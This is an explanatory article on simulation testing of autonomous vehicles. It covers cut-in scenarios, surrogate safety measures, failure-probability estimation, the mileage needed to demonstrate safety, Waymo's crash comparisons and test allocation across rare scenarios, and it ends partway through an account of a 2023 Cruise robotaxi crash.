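# Testing robots and autonomous vehicles in simulation: why rare catastrophic scenarios are over-represented and how they are counted

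## What does a simulated safety test measure?

Companies that build self-driving cars, delivery machines and other robots do much of their safety testing in simulation. A computer program replaces the road or warehouse, and the machine's own software navigates it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes three parts of such a test: a system, its environment, and a safety requirement, such as not colliding with pedestrians. Testers vary what happens in the environment and check whether the system meets the requirement. They usually treat the system as a black box, feeding it inputs and recording its outputs without reasoning about its inner workings. A driving system with large neural networks is too complex for a mathematical proof of safety.

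A simulated crash hurts no one, and the tester can choose the situation instead of waiting for it, run thousands of copies in parallel, and rerun the same set after each software change. *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo automatically simulated millions of miles of driving with new release candidates. Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed testing experts at nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026). Two of the experts gave the cost, slowness and danger of physical tests as reasons to move suitable work into simulation.

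Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence that a vehicle is safe, with conditions. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules for fully automated driving, as WAM reported in *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under these rules, manufacturers must validate their vehicles through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must show that their virtual tools meet credibility criteria. A proposed amendment from the same month, which GlobalAutoRegs lists under *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

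### One cut-in from start to finish

On a highway, a car changes lanes into the gap in front of an automated vehicle, a maneuver engineers call a cut-in. The automated vehicle is the *system under test*, meaning the vehicle, robot or software whose safety the tester wants to measure. Its *operational design domain* is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker intends it to work, such as dry highways at up to 110 km/h. A tester would learn little from a crash on an icy mountain pass if the maker never meant the vehicle to drive there. The term also appears in law, where the European Commission uses it to define automated valet parking.

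A *scenario* is a short course of events with stated starting conditions and stated behaviour of the other road users. For a cut-in, where another car moves into the automated vehicle's lane, the tester has to specify at least the speeds of both vehicles, the gap between them and how quickly the other car moves across. These details determine whether the test is fair. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, as reproduced by Lexploria, applies its cut-in requirement only if the other car holds a steady speed below that of the automated vehicle and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In situations that the regulation does not specify, the automated vehicle is compared with how far a competent and careful human driver could minimise the risk.

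Suppose the automated vehicle travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the other car at 22, and the gap at the moment of the cut-in is 20 metres. The simulator advances in small steps, perhaps a tenth of a second each. At every step it gives the driving software a picture of the surroundings, takes back a steering and braking command, moves the vehicles accordingly, and begins again. This is a *closed loop*: the system's actions change what happens next. If the software needs half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared until the speeds match, the vehicle loses 4 metres of gap before braking and another 5.3 while braking. The closest approach is 10.7 metres. The tester records it, notes that nothing collided, and repeats the run with shorter gaps. (The vehicle is invented and the figures are plain arithmetic.)

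| Starting gap | Time to collision at the start | Closest approach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.5 s | 10.7 m | No collision |
| 10 m | 1.25 s | 0.7 m | No collision |
| 8 m | 1.0 s | 0 m | Collision, closing at 4 m/s |

*Time to collision* is the time left before the vehicles touch if both keep their present speeds. Hayward introduced it in 1972, as *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) recounts. With $d$ for the gap from bumper to bumper, $v_e$ for the speed of the vehicle behind and $v_o$ for that of the vehicle in front,

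$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_e - v_o} \qquad \text{when } v_e > v_o .$$

Time to collision is the best-known *surrogate safety measure*, a continuous measure of closeness to failure. A record of collisions alone would treat the 20-metre run and the 10-metre run as the same, although half a metre more of braking distance would have been a minor matter in one and nearly a crash in the other. Traffic engineers often call anything below 1.5 seconds a conflict. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment of a Vehicle-to-Infrastructure based Road* (2020) takes that threshold from a model of the US Federal Highway Administration. By this standard the 10-metre run is a conflict and the 20-metre run, whose time to collision never falls below 2 seconds, is not. Near misses are far more frequent than crashes, so the measure provides information even from runs that end safely. It can also guide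 a search algorithm, because a shrinking closest approach shows that the search is heading towards a failure.

The formula has two well-known weaknesses that matter for cut-ins. First, it treats a vehicle as safe whenever it is no faster than the one ahead, however small the gap. If a car cuts in two metres ahead at the same speed, the formula gives no time to collision, though a crash could follow if that car braked even briefly. Second, it assumes that both vehicles are already in the same lane, so it leaves out the sideways movement that creates the danger. Researchers have proposed many modifications and alternatives. *PRISMA* (2023) lists, among others, a version that assumes the leading car is braking, and post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving the area of a possible collision and another reaching it. A good score on any of these measures is weaker evidence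 of safety than it appears if the measure omits the movement that leads to the crash.

The tester also has to define failure. Contact between vehicles is the obvious choice for a cut-in, but a requirement can be stricter. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. If such a rule is written in a formal language, a computer can check it at every moment of a run and calculate by how much the aircraft met or violated it.

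### What the simulator computes and what it leaves out

Two simulators can run the same cut-in but test different parts of the vehicle. The simplest method is to replay a recorded drive. The camera images and laser scans are real, so replay suits tests of whether the software recognises the other car and predicts its path. But in plain replay, which *From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation* (2023) ranks as the lowest level, nothing in the recording can change. If the software commands hard braking, the gap on the recording still shrinks exactly as it did for the original driver. This is called an *open-loop* test. *HUGSIM* (2024) notes that without feedback, the long-term consequences of departing from the recorded drive remain unexplored.

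Some simulators start from a recording and compute the rest. Waymo's closed-loop runs began at a chosen moment in a log and continued with simulated data. *DriveE2E* (2025) lets the tested vehicle move freely through computer-generated views, while all other traffic follows recorded paths. This traffic is realistic but does not react to the tested vehicle. If the tested vehicle brakes harder than the original driver did, a car behind may stay on its recorded path and hit it. The tester then has to decide whether the crash is a meaningful result.

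A simulator can also represent a scene without images, as a list of objects with their positions, speeds and sizes, and move the objects according to rules. This takes little computing power and works well for testing planning and control, the parts of the software that choose a path and carry it out. It doesn't test perception, because the simulator gives the software each object's position directly, so the software can't fail to detect a car cutting in.

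A simulator must also produce sensor data to test perception in a closed loop. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) names CARLA and MetaDrive as simulators that can do this, while *HUGSIM* reconstructs scenes from real footage to make them photorealistic. Lighting, shadows, reflections and the behaviour of materials remain hard to reproduce. The experts Song and colleagues interviewed mentioned these difficulties even for 3D Gaussian splatting, a recent technique for rebuilding a scene from photographs.

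All of this can run on ordinary computers, so it can miss faults in the vehicle's own electronics. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real components to the simulated world; in a vehicle-in-the-loop test, they connect a whole vehicle. These tests reveal delays and hardware faults. One interviewee said a neural network may behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the onboard computer, which matters in a cut-in where losing half a second means losing four metres. But real hardware cannot run faster than real time, and no company owns thousands of test rigs, so testers lose much of the scale that drew them to simulation. The surroundings are also still simulated. The *simulation gap*, the difference between what happens in the simulator and what would happen in reality, therefore depends on which part of the vehicle engineers are testing.

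### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

The 8-metre run exposed a failure, but how dangerous the vehicle is also depends on how often cars cut in that closely. Repeating the run at 8 metres can't measure that frequency. It is part of the *nominal distribution*, the probabilities with which scenarios occur in real operation. *Exposure* is how often the vehicle meets a given kind of scenario, per mile, hour or task. *Severity* is how much harm a failure does. A bump at a closing speed of 4 metres per second and driving under a lorry are both failures, but the bump is less severe. A *rare catastrophic scenario* is one that the vehicle seldom meets but in which a failure could cause grave harm.

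The *failure probability* is the chance of a defined failure per run, mile or hour under the nominal distribution. Corso and colleagues write it as

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is everything the environment does during a run, such as the other car's speed and when it moves over. The simulator $f$ turns $\mathbf{x}$ into a course of events, and $\psi$ is the set of courses that satisfy the safety requirement. The term in braces is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these values, weighting each $\mathbf{x}$ by $p(\mathbf{x})$, which describes how likely it is in reality.

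A made-up example shows how much that weight matters. Say a vehicle meets one cut-in every 50 miles, and one cut-in in 10,000 leaves a gap of less than 10 metres. The vehicle then meets one of these tight cut-ins every 500,000 miles. The tester simulates 1,000 of them, in the proportions in which tight cut-ins really occur, and 200 end in a collision. The vehicle therefore collides in 20 percent of tight cut-ins, or once per 2.5 million miles. Reporting 20 percent as the risk in any cut-in would overstate the contribution of the tight ones ten-thousandfold. The tester had good reason to concentrate on tight cut-ins, since a simulation of ordinary traffic would have needed about ten million cut-ins to produce the same thousand. The *test distribution*, meaning the probabilities with which the tester draws scenarios, may differ from the nominal one as long as the calculation corrects for the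 difference. *Importance sampling* does this by weighting each result.

Simulated tests serve two purposes, and a method that suits one may be useless for the other. The first is to find failures. *Falsification* is the search for any $\mathbf{x}$ that breaks the requirement; a variant looks for the most probable failure. Falsification can distort the traffic in any way, because a single failing run already gives the engineers something to repair. A search that finds no failures proves little, since they may lie in cases it did not test.

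The other purpose is to estimate how often failures occur, which Corso and colleagues consider important for acceptance and certification. The estimate requires a trustworthy $p(\mathbf{x})$ and must account for every important *failure mode* (a group of failures that come about in the same way) in its correct proportion. Falsification does not provide this. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. Two hundred collisions found this way may all come from the same braking fault.

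Research aimed at industry focuses heavily on finding critical scenarios rather than estimating the probability of failure. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one unnamed carmaker, four of whom proposed twelve open questions about testing. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.40 out of 5, both concerned end-to-end systems, in which one learned model handles everything from sensor data to driving. The credibility of simulation came next, at 4.20. Only five people voted, so the ranking is a rough guide. The researchers then selected, from 1,389 papers, 17 that addressed the top two questions. Sixteen of these are about generating critical scenarios, and only one of the sixteen, by Ji and colleagues, is meant to estimate a failure probability. The selection is small and covers only end-to-end driving, so it does not represent the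 whole field.

The practitioners already used techniques similar to the one in that paper, and said the main limitation was the number of variables in a realistic scenario. They valued a method that computes the hardest situations a vehicle could still manage, because differences between systems show most clearly near that limit. They doubted whether altered camera pixels correspond to anything a real sensor would record. Another obstacle was that many of the company's scenarios were still based on recorded drives that its engineers could not fully search or modify. A tester who cannot move a recorded car from 20 metres away to 8, for example, cannot find the gap at which the vehicle fails.

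## Why can road miles or random simulation not settle whether a system is safe?

The most direct way to measure a failure probability is to drive vehicles on public roads, or simulate ordinary traffic in its natural proportions, and count the failures. The results don't need to be corrected for over-represented scenarios, but this method takes too much driving when the failure is a death.

### What a record without failures proves

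Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large $p$ could be before such a clean record becomes implausible. Taking 5 percent as the limit of plausibility gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

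If a vehicle completes 1,000 simulated cut-ins without a collision, the statistical rule of three lets the tester claim with 95 percent confidence that it collides in fewer than 3 in 1,000 such cut-ins, or 0.3 percent. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, so the true rate could be anywhere below it, including zero.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Less serious outcomes take far fewer miles to test. The same calculation gives 3.9 million miles for reported injuries, which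 occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

A fleet needs the fewest miles when no deaths occur. If one death occurs, the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7, and the fleet needs 435 million miles to support the same claim. With two deaths, it needs about 580 million.

Showing an improvement over human drivers takes far more miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's figures for deaths, all at 95 percent confidence. The time in the last column is recalculated for a much larger fleet, using the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported driving in 2026.

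| Claim about the fatality rate | Miles | 100 cars | 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.3 years |
| Known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| 20 percent below human, with a 50 percent chance of detecting it | 5 billion | 225 years | 24 years |
| 20 percent below human, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 518 years | 55 years |
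| 5 percent below human, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 years | About 1,000 years |

The "chance of detecting it" is what statisticians call *power*. A vehicle can be safer than a human driver and still have a few unlucky crashes during the test, so that the numbers fail to show the difference. For a human rate $\lambda_0$ and a lower vehicle rate $\lambda$, the distance needed is

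$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda}\right)^2 .$$

Here $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence and $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.842 for 80 percent power. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so the required mileage rises steeply as the improvement gets smaller. A vehicle that halved the human fatality rate would need roughly 1.1 billion miles to demonstrate it, a tenth of the distance needed for a 20 percent improvement.

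Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, which makes their figures optimistic. The rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became better at protecting people. If a fleet needs decades to prove itself against the drivers of 2013, few people will still care about that comparison when the test ends.

### How many runs plain random simulation needs

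The speed of simulation might seem to remove the problem. The tester draws $N$ scenarios from the nominal distribution, counts $k$ failures and estimates $p$ as $\hat p = k/N$. Each run is a 0 or a 1 with variance $p(1-p)$, so the estimate has variance $p(1-p)/N$. Dividing its standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error $e$:

$$e = \frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{1-p}{p\,e^2}.$$

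Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10 percent takes 100 million runs. Those runs would produce about 100 failures, and the precision of the estimate depends on that count. A tester who stops after 100,000 runs has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures and estimating the probability as zero.

The 10 percent here is one standard deviation. A 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 10 percent requires almost four times as many runs, or 384 million. Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles come from the same formula, with miles in place of runs. Estimating a rate to within 20 percent at 95 percent confidence requires about 96 deaths, the number expected over that distance at the human rate.

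Faster computers shorten the wait but do not reduce $N$, the number of runs needed. If each run takes a minute of computing, 100 million runs would take one machine 190 years and a thousand machines ten weeks. If the thousand machines become ten times faster, the job takes a week. But if the engineers meanwhile make the vehicle ten times safer, $p$ drops to one in ten million, $N$ rises to a billion, and the job takes ten weeks again. Halving the error requires four times as many runs. The tester also has to repeat the work for each new version of the software. Measuring two versions to within 10 percent each is not enough to reliably detect that one is 10 percent safer, because the errors of both measurements affect the comparison.

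Simulation can supply the required number of miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of miles in simulation, more than the 8.8 billion above. But that total can't be used to calculate a fatality rate, for two reasons. Waymo describes using simulation to discover and test some of the rarest events before its cars meet them, and a mile selected for its difficulty cannot count as an ordinary mile. More importantly, the formula covers only the error that comes from chance. If simulated pedestrians step into the road half as often as real ones, the estimate will still be wrong after a trillion miles, even though its margin of error will be very small.

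### The curse of rarity

Rarity also makes it harder to improve the vehicle. The important events are so improbable that most available data contain little information about them, a problem Liu and Feng (2022) named in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They distinguish it from the "curse of dimensionality", Richard Bellman's term for how the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Both problems affect driving, because dangerous moments are rare and also depend on the weather, the road and the behaviour of everyone nearby.

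Liu and Feng's mathematical result concerns how a neural network learns, which it does by repeatedly adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to improve an average score. Each training example $x$ contributes an adjustment, $X = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$, and the training program averages $n$ of them. Liu and Feng divide the examples into ordinary ones, $A$, and critical ones, $B$, which make up a share $\rho_B$ of the total. They assume the adjustments from ordinary examples average to zero, so only critical examples contribute anything useful. Individual ordinary examples still move the parameters, though, and this noise cancels only over a great many examples.

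Liu and Feng then compare the average over all examples with one that sets every ordinary contribution to zero. Both are correct on average. With $\sigma_1^2$ for the variance per example of the full average and $\sigma_2^2$ for that of the filtered one, they prove that

$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\rho_B} \qquad\text{if}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[X^2\,\mathbb{1}_B\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[X^2\big]\,\rho_B .$$

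If one example in a million is critical, an average over all examples has at least a million times the variance of one filtered to the critical examples. Training on all of them would therefore need at least a million times as many examples to reach the same precision.

The result depends heavily on the condition on the right, an independence assumption that requires the squared adjustments to be as large, on average, in ordinary examples as in critical ones. Liu and Feng defend this for a network with random starting values, particularly early in training, but it is less convincing later, when the network already handles ordinary driving well and ordinary examples hardly change it. Without the assumption, they prove only that filtering doesn't increase the variance. If every ordinary contribution were exactly zero, filtering would change nothing.

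A crash count is an example of that last case. A run without a crash adds zero to the count, so the tester gains nothing by discarding it. The millionfold factor therefore applies to training, not testing. Testing is difficult because critical events are so rare, as in the sample-size formula. Filtering doesn't solve that problem in training either, because someone still has to collect a million examples to get one critical one. The solution in both cases is to produce critical events more often than they occur in reality.

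Deciding what belongs in $B$ is difficult. Liu and Feng argue that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses that it handled well. Much of a recorded crash may not belong in $B$ either, since the drive can be ordinary until another driver does something dangerous. Rarity also affects the software that predicts what other road users will do. If it overestimates the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour, the vehicle drives too cautiously, and if it underestimates that probability, the vehicle is unprepared. The same errors can occur in the models that control the other traffic in the simulator.

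Part of the paper is out of date. In 2022 Liu and Feng wrote that no Level 4 vehicles, which drive without human supervision under certain conditions, were commercially available, and that autonomous vehicles were still much less safe than human drivers. The first claim was true at most of cars that people could buy, because Waymo had opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars now crash less often than human drivers, so the second claim no longer holds, at least for its fleet.

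### What Waymo's mileage shows

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The human crash figures come from police reports and cover only surface streets. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

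| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Death alone | No separate comparison | | | Unsettled |

(The counts follow from Waymo's rounded percentages and differences. The intervals are plain arithmetic, using the exact Poisson method and treating the human figures as known.)

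Serious injuries are rare enough that three more or fewer crashes would visibly change the percentage, but the gap from 58 is far too large for chance to explain. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the comparison, covers less driving, 56.7 million miles, and reports statistically significant reductions in all three measured outcomes. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes fell by 96 percent (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). None of the eleven crash types showed a significant increase.

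Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not report them separately. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Even without a single death, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that its rate is no higher than the human one. The national rate is only a rough comparison, since it includes freeways and motorcycles. The number of miles still needed depends on how safe the cars are. If their fatality rate were 95 percent below the human one, they would very probably have no more than one death in 435 million miles, which would be enough to show that their rate is lower. If it were only 20 percent below, they would need the 11 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

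Waymo cites simulation as evidence of safety. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results are good evidence about how the software handles the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but they provide little evidence about new kinds that software might cause, because those don't appear in records of human crashes.

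Some of the narrower comparisons are also inconclusive. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 13, and 19 secondary crashes compared with 30, but neither difference is statistically significant. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes, a 100 percent reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, well above the human rate of 0.22.

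In an independent check by the IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026, *Rise of the machines*) read the written accounts of reported crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco the overall reduction was only 35 percent, and in Austin the rate was 4 percent higher than the human one, though the sample there was small. These city figures include crashes that only damaged property, so they don't directly contradict Waymo's larger reductions, but they show how much the result depends on which crashes are counted.

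Critics can reasonably object that the human drivers used for comparison include drunk people and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance comparison over 25.3 million miles that partly answers this. Waymo's property-damage claims were still 86 percent lower, and its injury claims 90 percent lower, than those of the latest generation of human-driven cars, many of which had driver assistance. Critics can also object that an empty taxi has nobody inside to hurt, and Auto Service World reports that nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the crashes IIHS counted had no occupants. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injuries did. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

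Nobody can make the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because they must report their crashes to the federal government but not their miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Its results also point to fewer intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the mix cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

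### Why old miles say less about new software and new cities

The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same failure probability, but Waymo's 271 million miles include many software releases. The company pools them because dividing them would leave too little data in each group. This is common practice in vehicle safety research, and the pooled data can be used to estimate the fleet's effect so far, but not to determine whether a recent update is safe.

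A new release starts with no miles. To show that its serious-injury rate is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, it would need about 14 million miles without such a crash, or three and a half weeks of driving by the whole fleet. For deaths it would need over a year, by which time the engineers would probably have replaced it. Detecting that an update has made things worse is harder still. If an update tripled the rate of serious-injury crashes from 0.01 to 0.03 per million miles, the expected number over the next 20 million miles would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and most likely there would be none in either case. Waymo had to issue recalls in 2026 despite its record. It evaluates each release candidate against a set of acceptance criteria before deployment, rather than relying on mileage to approve it.

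Miles driven before a software update are still some evidence of how safe the updated car is. If the update changes only how the car pulls over for passengers, the car probably behaves at intersections much as it did before. But that is an engineering argument about what changed, and the company has to support it with tests of the new software because the old mileage alone is not enough.

Moving to a new city changes the risks a car faces even if its software stays the same. On the streets that Waymo uses, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for this by comparing its cars with local drivers, but no adjustment can show how the cars would perform in conditions they have never driven in. The comparison includes no cities with appreciable snowfall and leaves out freeways.

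An invented example shows how little of the new driving has to be unfamiliar. Suppose a vehicle has a well-established crash rate on dry roads, and its rate on snow is a hundred times higher, which nobody knows because it has never driven there. In a city where 5 percent of its miles are on snow, the overall rate is

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 100 = 5.95$$

times the old one. A hundred million more dry miles would make the first term more precise and leave the second exactly as uncertain as before.

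## Why is a test of a rare catastrophic scenario worth more than one more ordinary test?

With a simulator, a tester can study driving in snow directly, without first driving another hundred million dry miles. But each run takes computing time, so the tester has to choose which scenario to run next, and neither rarity nor danger is a good enough guide by itself.

### Rare, dangerous, severe and novel

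People in the industry use "edge case" loosely for scenarios with any of four properties. A scenario is *rare* if its exposure is low, *dangerous* if the system under test often fails in it, and *severe* if a failure would do grave harm. It is *novel* if the system's training data and earlier tests contain little or nothing like it. Each invented scenario below has only one of these properties.

| Property | Scenario |
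|---|---|
| Rare | A vintage car passes on the far side of a divided highway. The training data include such cars, and the vehicle has no need to react. |
| Dangerous | The vehicle parks in a narrow garage every evening and scrapes its bumper one time in twenty. |
| Severe | The vehicle meets oncoming traffic on a country road all day long. It almost never drifts across the line, but a head-on crash could kill. |
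| Novel | A city replaces all its bus shelters. The vehicle passes hundreds of the new ones every day without trouble. |

Whether a scenario is novel to a system depends on the developers' data as well as on how rare the scenario is in the world. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, recalls in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that his team found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Apparently nobody had trained it in rain or in construction zones. Yellow raincoats aren't rare, but they were dangerous because they were new to that system.

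Familiar things can also combine in new ways. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross, and go. But it should stay stopped for a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole until the worker turns the sign. A driving system trained on thousands of examples of people, poles and stop signs may still not learn that difference.

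### Expected loss and the best split of tests

Exposure, failure probability and severity combine into one number, the *expected loss*. Sort the scenarios into groups. For each group $h$, let $w_h$ be its exposure (here, its share of all the scenarios the vehicle meets), $q_h$ the failure probability within the group, and $s_h$ the loss from one failure. The average loss per scenario is

$$R = \sum_h w_h\, q_h\, s_h .$$

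Novelty has no term of its own. It matters because nobody knows $w_h$ and $q_h$ well for scenarios that the developers have never seen.

A hypothetical system has two groups of scenarios, ordinary and rare. A failure in an ordinary scenario, such as a scraped bumper, causes one unit of loss, and a failure in a rare scenario causes a thousand units.

| | Ordinary | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
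| Failure probability | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| Loss per failure | 1 | 1,000 |
| Contribution to expected loss | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Share of expected loss | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Best share of tests | 20% | 80% |

Five of every six failures happen in ordinary scenarios because the vehicle meets so many of them, but rare catastrophic scenarios account for nearly all the expected loss.

To estimate $R$, the tester runs $n_h$ tests in each group, takes the fraction that fail as the estimate of $q_h$, and multiplies it by the group's real exposure and severity. That multiplication keeps the extra rare tests from inflating the result, as importance weights do for individual scenarios. The variance of the estimate is

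$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \sum_h \frac{a_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad a_h = w_h\, s_h \sqrt{q_h(1-q_h)} .$$

One more test in a group lowers the variance by $a_h^2/[n_h(n_h+1)]$. The tester can improve the estimate by moving tests to groups where this gain is larger. The gains even out when the number of tests in each group is proportional to $a_h$, which is exposure times severity times the square root of $q_h(1-q_h)$. Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. In the example, $a_h$ is about 0.01 for the ordinary group and 0.04 for the rare one, so the rare group should get 80 percent of the tests, 8,000 times its natural share.

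Suppose the tester divides 10,000 runs in natural proportions, so that only one is rare. The vehicle has an 80 percent chance of passing that run, in which case the estimated loss is about 200 times too low. If it fails, the estimate is five times too high. A second rare run would reduce the variance about 800 million times as much as one more ordinary run. With 8,000 rare runs and 2,000 ordinary ones, the standard error is only 2.5 percent of the true loss. Reaching that precision in natural proportions would take 64 million runs.

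The rule requires a guess at $q_h$, the quantity the tester is trying to measure, which a small trial in each group can supply. The guess can be rough, since even an equal split between the two groups raises the error only to 2.9 percent. But if the trial finds no failures in a group, the formula assigns that group no further tests, so the tester should set a minimum number of tests for every group.

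The severity figure needs more care and must be justified. If a rare failure has a severity of 10 units instead of 1,000, the rare group should get only about 4 percent of the tests, which is still 385 times its natural share.

### When ordinary tests are worth more

The term $q(1-q)$ is largest when the system fails half the time and zero when it always passes or always fails. If the system failed every test in the example's rare group, the group's expected loss would be five times higher, but the rule would assign it no further tests. The engineers would already know that the system fails there and should repair the fault. Once they have reduced the failure probability to 0.0001, the rare group should get about 9 percent of the tests.

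Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), at the University of Michigan's Mcity test facility, applied a similar idea to cut-ins in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic to map the range of realistic gaps and speeds. For each combination of gap and speed, they calculated the least braking that would avoid a collision. They then sorted the combinations into five risk levels by comparing that braking with how hard human drivers brake. They discarded the trivial level, where the vehicle hardly has to do anything, and the infeasible level, where no vehicle could avoid the crash. They sampled the remaining levels most densely where the risk was high.

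It is harder to show that a system always passes than that it always fails. By the rule of three, the failure probability can still be as high as 0.003 after 1,000 passes in a row. Multiplying that by the rare group's exposure and severity gives a possible loss of 0.0003, three times the contribution of all the ordinary scenarios. The tester therefore needs more consecutive passes before moving on from a severe group than from a mild one.

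The best split also depends on how mature the system is. If the ordinary failure probability is 0.01 instead of 0.0001, the ordinary group should get 71 percent of the tests, even though the rare group still causes two thirds of the loss. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, appears to be at this stage. In Liu and colleagues' simulated traffic, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. They also found that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault that can be found without testing rare scenarios.

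### What Cruise's car did after the collision

A failure's severity also depends on what the system does next. On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

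The pedestrian had crossed against the signal and stopped in the lane beside the Cruise car. A human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and she ended up in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have avoided her if it had braked at that moment. It sent its braking command half a second later, hit her at 18.6 mph, and ran over her with a front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then started moving again one twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

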